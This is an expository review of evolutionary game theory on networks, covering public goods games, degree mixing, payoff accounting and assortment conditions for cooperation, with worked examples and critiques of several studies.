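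A defector always earns more than a cooperator within the same group, so a cooperator can outearn a defecting neighbour only through groups that the neighbour does not belong to. In *Inter-groups information exchange drives Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Gracia-Lázaro, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2014) tested how much this matters by placing 1,000 players in 1,000 groups of ten and varying the weight that players gave to a partner's earnings from other groups. At full weight, cooperation took hold when $M$ reached about 9 with a cost per game and about 7 with a cost per player, but at zero weight it never took hold.

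### Why the cost rule matters on scale-free networks

Marta Santos simulated 1,000 players with an average degree of 4, half of them cooperating at the start. Players accumulated payoffs and updated their strategies by proportional imitation. In a well-mixed population playing in groups of five, cooperation would need $M>5$.

| Network | Cost rule | $M$ at which cooperation starts to survive |
|---|---|---|
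| Every player has the same degree | Either | about 3.5 |
| Grown scale-free | Per game | about 2.5 |
| Grown scale-free | Per player | about 1.25 |

The smallest groups in the scale-free networks have three members, so a player loses by contributing to any group when $M$ is below 3. Cooperation therefore survived in real dilemmas under both cost rules.

Hubs have an advantage because they join many groups. When Santos counted only the group that each player hosted, with a cost per game, the scale-free network lost its advantage and cooperation again needed an $M$ of about 3.5. Group sizes still varied in that test, but every player took part in only one group.

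In a typical run with a cost per player at $M=1.7$, the 17 best-connected players soon all cooperated and kept cooperating. At first, players with fewer links turned to defection, but they later followed the hubs and cooperated. Some defectors remained, and all of them ended up in the poorest class.

Other changes that favour hubs have similar effects. Perc and colleagues report that cooperation does better when poorly connected cooperators contribute the most, or when the best-connected players receive the largest share of each pot. It does worse when contributions rise with degree.

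### A cooperating star against a defecting star

Two linked hubs show how such an advantage arises. Suppose each hub has $L$ leaves, everyone in one star cooperates, everyone in the other defects, and cooperating costs 1 per game. Each hub has $L+1$ neighbours, so its own group has $L+2$ members and it plays $L+2$ games.

The cooperating hub receives $M(L+1)/(L+2)$ from its own group, where only the other hub fails to pay. Each of its leaves hosts a group of two cooperators, which gives the hub $M$, so the leaves' groups bring in $LM$. In the defecting hub's group, the cooperating hub is the only contributor and gets back $M/(L+2)$. After costs, its payoff is

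$$\Pi_C=M(L+1)-(L+2).$$

The defecting hub collects the same shares from the two groups that the hubs have in common, which add up to $M$, and nothing from its own leaves. So $\Pi_D=M$, and the cooperating hub earns more when

$$M>1+\frac2L.$$

The threshold for $M$ is 1.5 with four leaves per hub, 1.2 with ten and 1.04 with 50. With ten leaves and $M=1.5$, the cooperating hub earns 4.5 and the defecting hub earns 1.5. At $M=1.1$, the cooperating hub earns 0.1 and the defecting hub earns 1.1, so the cooperating hub may copy the defecting one.

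As in the prisoner's dilemma, winning this contest does not guarantee that cooperation spreads through the second star. At $M=1.5$ the converted hub receives 9.25 and contributes 12, for a net payoff of −2.75, while each of its ten defecting leaves earns 1. The hub earns more than its leaves only if $M>2(L+2)/(L+1)$, which is about 2.18 with ten leaves.

The table compares the two cost rules at ten leaves per hub. The thresholds for a cost per player follow from Santos's formulas.

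| Condition | Cost per game | Cost per player |
|---|---|---|
| A lone cooperating hub earns more than its defecting leaves | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| The hub of a cooperating star earns more than the hub of a defecting star | 1.20 | 0.34 |
| The converted hub earns more than its defecting leaves | 2.18 | 1.24 |

The choice of cost rule makes no difference for a lone cooperator, because it scales all payoffs by the same factor. It matters when cooperators of different degrees share a group. With a cost per player, a leaf contributes 1/2 to each of its two groups, while a hub with 11 neighbours contributes only 1/12 to each of its 12. At $M=1.5$, the converted hub then receives 0.65 from the other hub's group and contributes 1 in total. With a cost per game, it receives 1.5 from that group and contributes 12 in total.

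A defecting hub undermines itself here, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. Santos considers a double star with a cost per player, in which one hub defects and everyone else cooperates, and shows that the defector's payoff advantage over its own leaves is always larger than its advantage over the other hub. The leaves therefore tend to switch to defection first, which lowers the defecting hub's payoff before it can convert the other hub.

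### What mixing by degree does to the groups

Rong and Wu also used a double star to explain how mixing affects cooperation in *Effect of the degree correlation in public goods game on scale-free networks*. In assortative networks, hubs form a core and have little influence on the low-degree players at the periphery, so defection spreads easily. In disassortative networks, hubs rarely communicate with one another and mostly keep their initial strategies, which lets cooperators persist at very low multiplication factors. Perc and colleagues add that cooperation began at a lower $M$ in disassortative networks.

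Cooperation does poorly in a periphery without hubs, as a row of players with two neighbours each illustrates. Suppose everyone to the left of some point cooperates, everyone to the right defects, and the cost is 1 per game. The last cooperator belongs to groups with three, two and one contributors, so it earns $M+2M/3+M/3-3=2M-3$. The first defector belongs to groups with two, one and no contributors and earns $M$. The cooperator therefore earns more only when $M>3$. But since each group has three members, a contributor then gets back more than the cost of its own contribution, and there is no dilemma. When $M<3$, defection spreads along the row.

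Removing the link between the two hubs lets cooperators survive at low $M$. In a separate star where everyone cooperates, the hub earns $(L+1)(M-1)$, each leaf earns $2(M-1)$, and nobody has a defector to copy. In a separate star where everyone defects, all earn zero. Both stars keep their strategies at any $M$ above 1, whereas with the link in place and ten leaves per hub, the cooperating hub would be at risk whenever $M$ was below 1.2. As in the prisoner's dilemma, isolation also preserves the defecting star, so Rong and Wu's finding is evidence about the persistence of cooperation rather than its level.

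A double star can test only part of the explanation. It shows which of its two hubs is likely to copy the other, but it has no periphery because every leaf is next to a hub. The claim that defection spreads among remote players therefore rests on the behaviour of the full scale-free networks.

In public goods games, unlike two-player games, whether a network is assortative or disassortative also affects the net cost of cooperating, because a player recovers only $M/n$ of its contribution to a group of $n$. A hub linked to low-degree players belongs to small groups, which return much of its contribution, while a hub linked to other hubs belongs to large groups, which return little. The table gives the net cost of cooperating in all of a player's groups at $M=1.5$.

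| Player | Neighbours | Paid in | Returned to the player | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub with 10 neighbours | Leaves | 11 | 7.64 | 3.36 |
| Hub with 10 neighbours | Hubs with 10 neighbours | 11 | 1.50 | 9.50 |
| Leaf | Hub with 10 neighbours | 2 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| Leaf | Another leaf | 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

If everyone contributes, each group returns a total of $M$ to its members, so rewiring redistributes these returns among players without changing their sum over the network. Assortative mixing makes hubs lose more by cooperating and leaves lose less, and disassortative mixing does the reverse. Changing $r$ may therefore affect cooperation because hubs influence different players or because they face a harsher dilemma. Comparing networks with different $r$ cannot separate these effects.

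Later work supports the importance of hubs but does not resolve this problem. In *The different cooperative behaviors on a kind of scale-free networks*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2013) ran the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game on scale-free networks with identical degree sequences. Cooperation differed between the networks, and direct links between high-degree players had a crucial influence on it. The review *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020) likewise attributes the loss of cooperation in assortative networks to the weaker advantage of hubs that cooperate.

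### Players who trade places

Duh, Gosak and Perc (2021), in *Public goods games on random hyperbolic graphs with mixing*, report that assortative and disassortative mixing both reduced cooperation on every network they tried. They placed players on a disc in hyperbolic space, which produces networks with hubs, short paths and many closed triangles, as in real social networks. Cooperation was higher on networks with more unequal degrees. The effects of the two kinds of mixing differed most when mixing was rare and were almost the same when it was frequent.

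*Vpliv kompleksnih interakcij na razvoj sodelovanja v igri javnih dobrin* (Duh, Gosak and Perc, 2025), an overview in Slovene, uses "mixing" in a different sense, to mean that pairs of players exchange positions on the network. Assortative mixing swaps players with similar numbers of links, and disassortative mixing swaps players with very different numbers, such as one at the edge of the disc and one near its centre. The links stay in place, so $r$ never changes. The result concerns moving players, so it does not contradict the finding that a network with disassortative links can help cooperators.

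A swap can badly hurt cooperators even when both players have the same degree. In the double star with ten leaves per hub and $M=1.5$, the cooperating hub earns 4.5 and the defecting hub 1.5. If the two hubs exchange places, the defector earns 9 among the ten cooperating leaves, and the cooperator earns −3 among the defecting ones. Cooperating hubs earn high payoffs because their neighbours have copied them, and a swap separates a hub from those neighbours. Frequent swaps of either kind would keep breaking up such neighbourhoods, which may be why the two kinds of mixing converge.

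### Groups that do not follow from the links

The rule that each player hosts a group is a modelling convenience. According to *Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale* (2010), a network of links does not show which players form groups of more than two. Someone may work with ten people on five separate projects and never meet all ten at once. Perc and colleagues give an example of six people in four project groups. When these collaborations are drawn as a network, one person is linked to the other five, and the hosting rule produces six groups, one of which includes everybody.

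On a real network of scientific authors and their articles, cooperation was higher when each article's coauthors formed a group than when each author hosted a group of all their coauthors. This held under both cost rules.

Gómez-Gardeñes, Vilone and Sánchez (2011), in *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities*, then asked whether unequal numbers of contacts still help cooperation when all groups are the same size. They built populations of 5,000 players in groups of three, four or five. In some populations, newcomers chose partners at random, so most players belonged to similar numbers of groups. In others, newcomers favoured partners who already belonged to many groups, which made membership scale-free. Each result was an average over 100 starting arrangements in which about half the players cooperated.

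| Update rule | Cost per game | Cost per player |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | Same starting point; random does better beyond it | Scale-free starts earlier; random overtakes it at high $M$ in groups of four or five |
| Copy a neighbour with probability proportional to its payoff | No difference | Scale-free starts slightly earlier |
| Copy the highest-earning neighbour | Same starting point; random reaches full cooperation sooner | Scale-free starts earlier; random reaches full cooperation sooner |

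Under proportional imitation with a cost per game, cooperation began in both populations when $M$ was about half the group size, but rose much more slowly in the scale-free population. With a cost per player, it began at about a fifth of the group size in the scale-free population and still at about half in the random one. Random populations always ended with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, while some scale-free populations settled into a mixture.

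These results suggest that much of the benefit Santos found on scale-free networks came from the hosting rule, which gives hubs both many memberships and large groups. As another reason, Perc and colleagues mention Peña and Rochat's finding that groups overlap heavily when players host their neighbours, particularly on scale-free networks, and that overlap favours cooperation.

None of these experiments varied degree mixing. Fixed group sizes would help test its effect, because every group would then return the same share of a contribution to the player who made it. Rewiring could no longer reduce the net loss from contributing for some players and increase it for others, so any remaining effect of mixing would have to come from who meets and copies whom.

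### An exact threshold for any network

In *Public goods games on any population structure*, Wang and Su (2024) extend the method of meeting times from two-player games to groups that players host. For any network, they calculate the critical multiplication factor above which weak selection favours cooperation. They normally assume averaged payoffs and a fixed cost per game.

On a star, death-birth updating never favours cooperation in the donation game, but in the public goods game it does so above a critical $M$ of 4. As in the donation game, payoffs matter only when the hub dies and its leaves compete to replace it. The leaves all receive the same share of the hub's group and the same benefit from the hub's own contributions, so they differ only in what they contribute and what they get back from the groups they host. A cooperating leaf contributes 1 to each of its two groups and gets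 back $M/2$ from its own group of two, so it has the advantage when $M/2>2$.

At that point, however, self-interested players would contribute anyway, so there is no dilemma left. On a star with $n$ leaves, a leaf that switches to cooperation gains $M/2+M/(n+1)-2$, whatever the others do. This gain is positive when $M$ exceeds $4(n+1)/(n+3)$, which is below 4 for a star of any size and equals 3.33 with nine leaves. The hub would also gain by contributing. When $M$ is between 3.33 and 4 on the nine-leaf star, selection works against cooperation by leaves that would profit from it.

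Linking the hubs of several stars makes a real difference. With $m$ large stars whose hubs are all linked to one another, death-birth updating gives

$$M^*=\frac{12m-4}{9m-7}.$$

| Large stars, death-birth updating, averaged payoffs | Donation game, critical $b/c$ | Public goods game, critical $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| One star | none | 4 |
| Two stars, hubs linked | 5/2 | 20/11, or 1.82 |
| Very many stars, hubs linked | 3/2 | 4/3 |

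When $M$ is 1.82 or 4/3, both hubs and leaves would still lose by contributing, so cooperation spreads despite the dilemma. The two columns use different scales, though. A two-player public goods game is a donation game in which a cooperator gives its partner $M/2$ at a net cost of $1-M/2$. An $M$ of 1.82 then corresponds to a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10, so the group game is not necessarily easier for cooperators.

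With accumulated payoffs, the threshold for joined stars approaches 1 as leaves are added, as expected from the condition for the hub contest, $M>1+2/L$. Under proportional imitation, a converted hub must also earn more than its leaves before they copy it, which requires $M>2$ when cooperators pay the cost in every game. This requirement does not apply under death-birth updating, because a leaf's replacement always copies the hub.

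Wang and Su also examined all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players. Under death-birth updating, 99% had a critical $M$ between 0 and 30, and the only networks that never supported cooperation were those linking every player to every other. In the donation game, more than half the networks could not support cooperation under death-birth updating, and none could when players instead compared themselves with a single neighbour, as in the Fermi rule.

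Wang and Su attribute the advantage of group games to the return that a cooperator receives on its own contribution. However, the largest possible group in these networks has eight members, so at $M = 30$ a cooperator gets back much more than it contributes to any group. The count therefore shows that selection can usually favour cooperation at some $M$, but not how often it does so in a dilemma. Even a private gain from contributing does not guarantee that selection favours cooperation. In fully connected networks, all players belong to the same groups, so defectors earn more than cooperators however large $M$ is.

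The same caution applies to real networks. Among 16 tribes in the New Guinea highlands, with alliances or rivalries as links and an average degree of 7.25, the critical $M$ was between about 13 and 17, depending on the update rule and payoff accounting. The average group would have just over eight members, and in a group of that size a player already gets back the full value of their own contribution at a much lower $M$. Wang and Su note that their four real networks had stricter thresholds than networks with the same average degree where every player has the same number of neighbours.

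On scale-free networks of 100 players, making the degrees more unequal first helped cooperation slightly, then harmed it. In simulations of networks with similar average degrees, cooperation was easiest on a small-world network, harder on a random one and hardest on a scale-free one. By contrast, Santos found cooperation easier on scale-free networks than on networks where all players have the same degree, but used accumulated payoffs and strong selection. Closed triangles helped mainly under death-birth updating, where players compete with those two steps away and also share groups with them.

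These calculations do not test degree mixing directly. On the joined stars, a few links between hubs sharply lower the threshold but barely change $r$, as in the donation game.

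## Degree mixing under weak and strong temptation, and in other games

Rong, Li and Wang found that disassortative mixing lowers cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at moderate temptations but preserves some cooperation at very high ones. Tanimoto's results for mild and severe dilemmas are consistent with this. A dilemma becomes harsher when the temptation $T$ rises, but also when the payoff $S$ for cooperating with a defector falls, and in some games defection isn't always the better choice.

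### Cooperation across the whole range of payoffs

Wang and colleagues fixed the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0, and varied $T$ from 0 to 2 and $S$ from −1 to 1. They used 81 values of each, which gives 6,561 games of four kinds.

| | $S$ above 0 | $S$ below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ above 1 | Snowdrift: do the opposite of your partner | Prisoner's dilemma: always defect |
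| $T$ below 1 | Harmony game: always cooperate | Stag hunt: do the same as your partner |

Each simulation had 10,000 players on a scale-free network with an average degree of 4, and half started as cooperators. Players accumulated payoffs and copied each other by the Fermi rule with $K=0.1$. Wang and colleagues ran each game for 100,000 steps, averaged cooperation over the last 10,000, and repeated this up to 100 times. They compared a neutral network with networks rewired to mixing coefficients of 0.1, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.3.

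Assortative mixing shrank the range of games in which everyone ended up cooperating, more so at 0.3 than at 0.1. Disassortative mixing also lowered cooperation for most combinations of temptation and $S$, but at −0.3 in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators survived at a slightly higher temptation and a slightly lower $S$ than on the neutral network. Wang and colleagues expect stronger disassortative mixing to widen this region, but they did not go beyond −0.3. They present the results as colour maps and describe the gain only as slight, so the evidence that disassortative mixing helps under strong temptation is limited to one small region at one setting.

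The coefficient of −0.3 is also hard to compare with values from other studies, because it is probably not Newman's $r$, which cannot fall below about −0.23 in a grown network of this size and average degree. Wang and colleagues either measured mixing on another scale or used networks with unusually small hubs.

To explain the losses, they looked at who cooperated at $T=1.9$ and $S=0.5$, a snowdrift game in which 36% of a well-mixed population would cooperate. On the neutral network, cooperators occupied the hubs and formed one or two giant clusters. At both 0.3 and −0.3, they occupied fewer hubs, and their clusters were smaller and more numerous. Wang and colleagues report the same qualitative picture at other payoffs, but it can't hold where cooperators survive at −0.3 and die out on the neutral network, which then has no cooperators to occupy its hubs. They give the same explanation for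 this exception as Rong, Li and Wang, that isolated cooperating hubs resist invasion, but their analysis of hubs and clusters doesn't test it.

### What a link between hubs is worth in a mild game and a harsh one

The example of six linked hubs suggests why the effect of isolating hubs could depend on the payoffs. Each hub there has six leaves and links to the other five hubs, and three of the hubs cooperate. Suppose a defecting hub has already turned all its leaves into defectors and then copies a cooperating hub. It now earns 1 from each of three cooperating hubs and $S$ from each of eight defectors, made up of two hubs and six leaves. Each of its leaves earns $T$. The leaves will tend to follow it only if

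$$3+8S>T.$$

In a snowdrift game with $S=0.5$, the cooperating hub earns 7, so its leaves copy it at any temptation up to 2. At $S=-0.2$ the hub earns 1.4, and cooperation spreads to the leaves at $T=1.2$ but not at $T=1.6$, where the hub is likely to copy a leaf and defect again. At $S=-0.4$ the hub earns −0.2, so the leaves have no reason to copy it at any temptation.

Links between hubs can therefore bring cooperation back to a defecting star when temptation is weak. When temptation is strong, they no longer do this but still put cooperation at risk. Disassortative mixing removes these links, so it should hinder cooperation under weak temptation and help it under strong temptation.

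At $T=1.5$ and $S=0$, a cooperating hub in the example initially has a 0.27 probability per round of copying a defecting hub under the Fermi rule, compared with 0.066 under proportional imitation. Cooperating leaves of a defecting hub also switch faster under the Fermi rule, but their probability rises only from 0.55 to nearly 1. A defecting hub's payoff therefore has less time to collapse before a cooperating hub copies it.

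The example does not explain why Wang and colleagues found less cooperation at −0.1 than on a neutral network over most of the plane, while the results of Devlin and Treloar and of Nath and colleagues favour mild or moderate disassortative mixing. The latter two studies used proportional imitation and kept $S$ at 0, which covers only the boundary between the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma. The conflict could come from the copying rule or from the other games in the plane, and running both rules on the same rewired networks would show which.

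### Earning on one network and copying on another

People may do business with one set of contacts and imitate another. Wang and colleagues modelled this with two layers that contain the same players but different links. Players earn their payoffs from neighbours in the first layer and pick someone to copy from their neighbours in the second. Rewiring preserves each player's degree, so a hub in one layer is also a hub in the other.

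They tried every combination of assortative, disassortative and neutral layers. Cooperation fell below the neutral single network whenever the two layers had different mixing.

| Earning layer | Copying layer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assortative | Disassortative | Full cooperation disappears even at small temptations |
| Disassortative | Assortative | Cooperators and defectors coexist in slightly more games, but cooperation falls overall |
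| Neutral | Assortative | Cooperators die out at moderate temptations, especially in the snowdrift game |
| Neutral | Disassortative | Worse still, with no full cooperation even at small temptations |
| Assortative or disassortative | Neutral | Cooperation falls further as mixing gets stronger |

Wang and colleagues explain that in the first case, low-degree defectors have access to the hubs in the copying layer, so cooperating hubs with high payoffs gain little from their links to one another. In the opposite case, hubs can copy each other's cooperation but don't earn enough from one another to sustain it.

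Separate layers harm cooperation for a simpler reason, whatever their mixing. A defecting hub that plays with ten players, five of them cooperators, and is copied by ten others earns 7.5 at $T=1.5$. It still earns 7.5 after its followers turn to defection, because it doesn't play with them. A cooperating hub in the same position earns 5 and gains nothing by converting its followers. On a single network, each hub would play with the same players who copy it, so converting them would cut the defecting hub's payoff to zero and double the cooperating hub's.

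The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of mixing, because layers with equal coefficients are identical in the model, while layers with different coefficients have different links. It lacks a comparison with a pair of neutral layers that have different links. If cooperation fell just as far there, the mismatch would be the cause. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Ohtsuki and others, who concluded that cooperation is always harder when the networks for earning and copying differ.

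The review *Multilayer Network Science* (2024) cites the result as evidence that combining assortative and disassortative layers can hamper cooperation. It also describes models in which "degree correlation" means that a player with many links in one layer tends to have many in another. With such correlations, average cooperation settled near one half almost regardless of the payoffs. This correlation is between one player's degrees in different layers, so it has no bearing on whether hubs should link to hubs.

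### Easy and hard games in a model of tax evasion

Chica, Hernández and colleagues (2021) found in *An Evolutionary Game Model for Understanding Fraud in Consumption Taxes* that the effect of mixing changes direction with the difficulty of the game. Their players are companies that trade with their neighbours. Cooperators declare their value added tax correctly, and defectors hide a share $\alpha$ of the tax due on each transaction. The model draws on 2002 declarations by businesses in the Canary Islands. Players average their payoffs over their trading partners and copy strategies by the Fermi rule, with a 1% chance per step of choosing one at random.

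Chica and colleagues rewired sparse and dense scale-free networks with Xulvi-Brunet and Sokolov's method, setting its parameter $p$ to 0.5 or 1. On sparse networks, disassortative mixing favoured cooperation when the game was hard (high $\alpha$), while assortative mixing favoured it when the game was easy.

This looks like the claim about mild and harsh dilemmas, but a high $\alpha$ is not the same thing as a high temptation. In the standard settings, an honest company gets a reputational reward of 1 per transaction, and an evader expects an audit with probability 0.5, a fine of 1.5 times the hidden tax and an inspection cost of 1. For a link on which the tax due is $d$, the conditions that Chica and colleagues derive become:

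- when $\alpha d$ is below 4, honesty pays whatever the partner does
- when $\alpha d$ is between 4 and 6, the game is a stag hunt
- when $\alpha d$ is above 6, evasion pays, and two evaders earn more than two honest companies.

The tax due is 10 on 98% of links and about 458 on the rest, or 19 on average. For the average link, honesty is therefore the better choice until $\alpha$ reaches 0.21, and mutual evasion earns the players more than mutual honesty once $\alpha$ passes 0.32. The first threshold agrees with the simulated well-mixed population, which cooperated only when $\alpha$ was 0.2 or less. In a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators always earn more than two defectors, however high the temptation. The tax games least favourable to honesty are therefore not dilemmas for the players, who both earn more by evading, although the treasury loses.

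At $\alpha=0.4$, an evader gains 0.5 on an ordinary link and about 45 on a large one. An evader with three partners, one of them a large account, averages 15 per link, while an evading hub with 100 partners and two large accounts averages 1.4. An honest company never averages more than 1. The players most worth copying are therefore small evaders with one lucrative link, not hubs, so the isolation of hubs is unlikely to explain why disassortative networks did better.

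Path length is another possible explanation. The two most distant players were 283 links apart in the fully assortative sparse network, compared with 12 before rewiring and 15 after fully disassortative rewiring. Strategies spread slowly through a network with paths as long as those in the assortative one, and each simulation ran for only 1,000 time steps. Chica and colleagues report that all runs settled down, but they show this only for the base version of the model, so the assortative networks may have needed longer.

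### A reported reversal in a study with memory

In *On the effect of memory on the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Lotfi and Rodrigues (2022) write that assortative mixing impairs cooperation at small temptations but can improve it as the temptation rises. This is the reverse of what Rong, Li and Wang found.

Their own description of the simulations contradicts both statements. Without memory, neutral and assortative scale-free networks had more cooperation at small temptations, and disassortative networks had more at large ones. Cooperation on assortative networks fell faster as the temptation rose. On random networks, which have no hubs, mixing made no difference. Rong, Li and Wang reported this pattern.

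Nothing in the study's design would explain a reversal either. Lotfi and Rodrigues simulated 2,000 players with an average degree of 4 in a nearly weak prisoner's dilemma, using accumulated payoffs and proportional imitation. Nath and colleagues used the same payoff and imitation rules and found the least cooperation on strongly assortative networks. The most likely explanation is that Lotfi and Rodrigues's abstract and conclusion swap assortative and disassortative mixing.

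One variation did raise cooperation on disassortative networks, where many low-degree players have a hub as a neighbour. In some runs, players chose whom to copy with probability proportional to degree, so a player with one neighbour of degree 50 and one of degree 2 would pick the hub 96% of the time instead of half the time.

Lotfi and Rodrigues then gave players memory, so that they judged a neighbour by its average payoff over the last 1, 5 or 20 rounds. Longer memory increased cooperation and weakened the effect of mixing, and neutral scale-free networks had the most cooperation. Results were similar when players also averaged their own past payoffs.

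The gain from memory is surprising, because memory weakens the process by which defecting hubs ruin themselves. With a memory of five rounds, a defecting hub that earned 7.5 in one round and nothing in the next four still has an average of 1.5, so its neighbours may keep copying it after its income has gone. Memory must help cooperation in some other way, which the simulations do not identify. The simulations do show that the advantage of disassortative mixing in harsh dilemmas isn't robust to a modest change in how players judge success.

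### Playing on a real friendship network

Rewired networks isolate the effect of mixing but lack much of the structure of real networks. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Social dilemmas in an online social network*, used a friendship network of 396,836 users and about 3.5 million links from Xiaonei, a Chinese site for students. They ran their simulations on a sample of 9,677 users with an average degree of about 10. Players accumulated payoffs and copied strategies by the Fermi rule with very little noise.

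In the weak prisoner's dilemma on the friendship network, cooperators survived at every temptation $T$ between 1 and 2, though only about 10% of players cooperated when $T$ was near 2. Cooperation was lower than on a grown scale-free network, especially at small temptations. In the snowdrift game, Fu and colleagues set $T=1+g$ and $S=1-g$, so a well-mixed population would have a share $1-g$ of cooperators. The friendship network had more, except when $g$ was near 0. About half of the runs with $T$ below 1.4 in the prisoner's dilemma, and about half of those with $g$ below 0.5 in the snowdrift game, ended with everyone cooperating.

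Fu and colleagues describe the network as disassortative and suggest that this lowered cooperation. But $r$ was −0.0036 in the full network and −0.0007 in the sample. With roughly 48,000 links in the sample, chance would typically move $r$ by about 0.005, so the coefficient is no evidence of disassortative mixing. It isn't good evidence of neutral mixing either, because $r$ shrinks towards 0 in large scale-free networks. The study didn't compare the network with a rewired version, so it can't show how mixing affected cooperation. The higher average degree, which Fu and colleagues also mention, is a likelier reason for the lower cooperation.

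Later work on friendship networks also supports the importance of degree and payoff accounting. *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (2020) uses an early college network from Facebook and reports that a median of 84% of players cooperated. Iyer and Killingback simulated the Facebook network of New Orleans, where users average 47.5 links and $r$ is 0.092, and found little cooperation in the donation game. By their rule of thumb, the benefit would have to exceed about 46 times the cost. In the snowdrift game, cooperation on the same network was only slightly above the well-mixed level.

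Hu and Wang (2009) report in *Disassortative mixing in online social networks* that many online networks are neutral or disassortative, unlike the offline social networks that Newman measured. One of them, Wealink, changed from assortative to disassortative over time. Any effect of degree mixing on cooperation could therefore change direction within a single network.

### The studies side by side

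The studies' results divide more clearly by whether payoffs were averaged or accumulated than by which game was played. Iyer and Killingback, and Chica and colleagues, averaged payoffs and found gains from assortative mixing. Where players accumulated payoffs, assortative mixing did worse or no better than neutral mixing, if Lotfi and Rodrigues's description of their simulations is right. Rong, Li and Wang's prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game in *Effect of the degree correlation in public goods game on scale-free networks* fit this pattern.

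Iyer and Killingback's averages over all cost-to-benefit ratios cannot be used to test the claim about mild and harsh dilemmas, because a loss of cooperation in mild games and a gain in harsh ones would cancel out.

| Study | Game | Payoffs | Update rule | Range of mixing | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, one network | Prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift, stag hunt | Accumulated | Fermi | −0.3 to 0.3, probably not on the scale of $r$ | Both kinds of mixing lower it, but −0.3 helps slightly in harsh prisoner's dilemmas |
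| Wang and colleagues, two layers | Same | Accumulated in one layer | Fermi, in the other layer | −0.3 to 0.3 in each layer | Every unequal combination lowers it |
| Nath and colleagues | Weak prisoner's dilemma | Accumulated | Proportional imitation | $r$ from about −0.3 to 0.3 (estimated) | Highest at moderately disassortative mixing |
| Devlin and Treloar | Weak prisoner's dilemma | Accumulated | Proportional imitation | $r$ from about −0.1 to 0 | Higher on mildly disassortative grown networks than on neutral ones |
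| Iyer and Killingback | Donation, snowdrift, coordination | One random game, equivalent to averaging | Fermi | $r$ from −0.1 to 0.2 | Assortative mixing raises it; disassortative mixing raises it slightly at an average degree of 4 |
| Chica and colleagues | Tax evasion | Averaged | Fermi, with random changes | Rewiring parameter 0.5 or 1, in both directions | Assortative better in easy games, disassortative better in hard ones |
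| Lotfi and Rodrigues, no memory | Weak prisoner's dilemma | Accumulated | Proportional imitation | Disassortative to assortative | Disassortative better at high temptation, although the abstract has the reverse |
| Lotfi and Rodrigues, with memory | Weak prisoner's dilemma | Accumulated, then averaged over past rounds | Proportional imitation | Disassortative to assortative | Neutral best, with a weaker effect of mixing |
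| Fu and colleagues | Weak prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift | Accumulated | Fermi | $r=-0.0007$ only | No comparison between levels of mixing |

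## Cooperators who meet cooperators

On a grid where every player has four neighbours, there is no degree mixing, but cooperators can still earn more than defectors if they are clustered together. This requires strategy assortment, $a$, which is how much more likely a cooperator is than a defector to meet a cooperator. The idea that cooperation depends on assortment began with this quantity, long before anyone measured degree correlations in networks.

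### How much assortment cooperators need

In the donation game, a cooperator expects $b\,P(C\mid C)-c$ per game and a defector expects $b\,P(C\mid D)$. Subtracting one from the other, cooperators earn more when

$$ab>c.$$

With $b=3$ and $c=1$, the assortment $a$ must exceed 1/3 for cooperators to earn more than defectors. In the line of eight players where the first four cooperate, $a$ is 5/7, and cooperators average 1.57 per game against 0.43 for defectors. If cooperators and defectors alternate along the line, $a$ is −1, and in every game the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3. The proportion of cooperators doesn't appear in the condition, so rare cooperators need as much assortment as common ones.

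The weak prisoner's dilemma is easier on rare cooperators. If cooperators hold a share $y$ of all link ends, then $P(C\mid C)=a+(1-a)y$ and $P(C\mid D)=(1-a)y$, and cooperators earn more per game when

$$\frac{a}{1-a}>(T-1)\,y.$$

At $T=1.5$, almost any positive $a$ is enough for cooperators to spread while they are very rare. They need $a$ above 0.2 when they hold half the link ends and above 1/3 when nearly everyone cooperates. If $a$ stayed at 0.2, cooperators and defectors would settle at half the link ends each. In the donation game with the same temptation ($b=3$, $c=1$), cooperators need $a$ above 1/3 however common they are.

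Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, work out the condition for public goods games. Take a group of $N$ players in which each contribution of 1 grows to $M$, and let $e_C$ and $e_D$ be the average number of cooperators among the other $N-1$ members that a cooperator and a defector face. A cooperator earns $(e_C+1)M/N-1$ and a defector earns $e_DM/N$, so cooperators do better when $e_C-e_D>N/M-1$. Since $e_C-e_D$ equals $(N-1)a$, the condition becomes

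$$a>\frac{N-M}{M(N-1)}.$$

For $N=5$ and $M=3$ the threshold is 0.17, so cooperators must have, on average, two thirds more of a cooperator among their four partners than defectors do. For the same group size and $M=1.5$, the threshold is 0.58. It rises towards $1/M$ as groups get larger, and reaches 0.32 for $N=50$ and $M=3$.

These conditions concern averages over the whole population, whereas players on a network compare themselves with particular neighbours. The difference is easy to see on a large random network where everyone has $k$ neighbours and selection is weak, so that copying is almost blind. A player who has just copied a neighbour is certain to match it. Its other $k-1$ neighbours are two links away from the player it copied, and their likeness to it is about $a^2$. For $a$ to hold steady, the average over all $k$ links must equal $a$:

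$$\frac{1+(k-1)a^2}{k}=a.$$

Apart from $a=1$, where everyone is alike, the solution is $a=1/(k-1)$. With four neighbours, copying alone produces an assortment of 1/3, so $ab>c$ would require $b/c>3$. Under death-birth updating, however, a cooperator and a defector competing for an empty place were both neighbours of the player who died and received the same from it. Only the cooperator's other $k-1$ links can give it an advantage, while it bears the cost on all $k$. The condition becomes $(k-1)ab>kc$, or $b/c>k$, the known threshold for networks of this kind, so local competition cancels part of the benefit of assortment.

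### From relatives to strangers

The condition $ab>c$ has the same form as W. D. Hamilton's 1964 rule for altruism between relatives, in which relatedness multiplies the benefit. Relatives assort because they inherit behaviour from the same ancestors. Suppose two siblings each copy the strategy of one of two unrelated parents, chosen at random. Half the time they copy the same parent and so match, and otherwise their strategies are independent. This gives $a=1/2$, so altruism between siblings spreads when $b>2c$.

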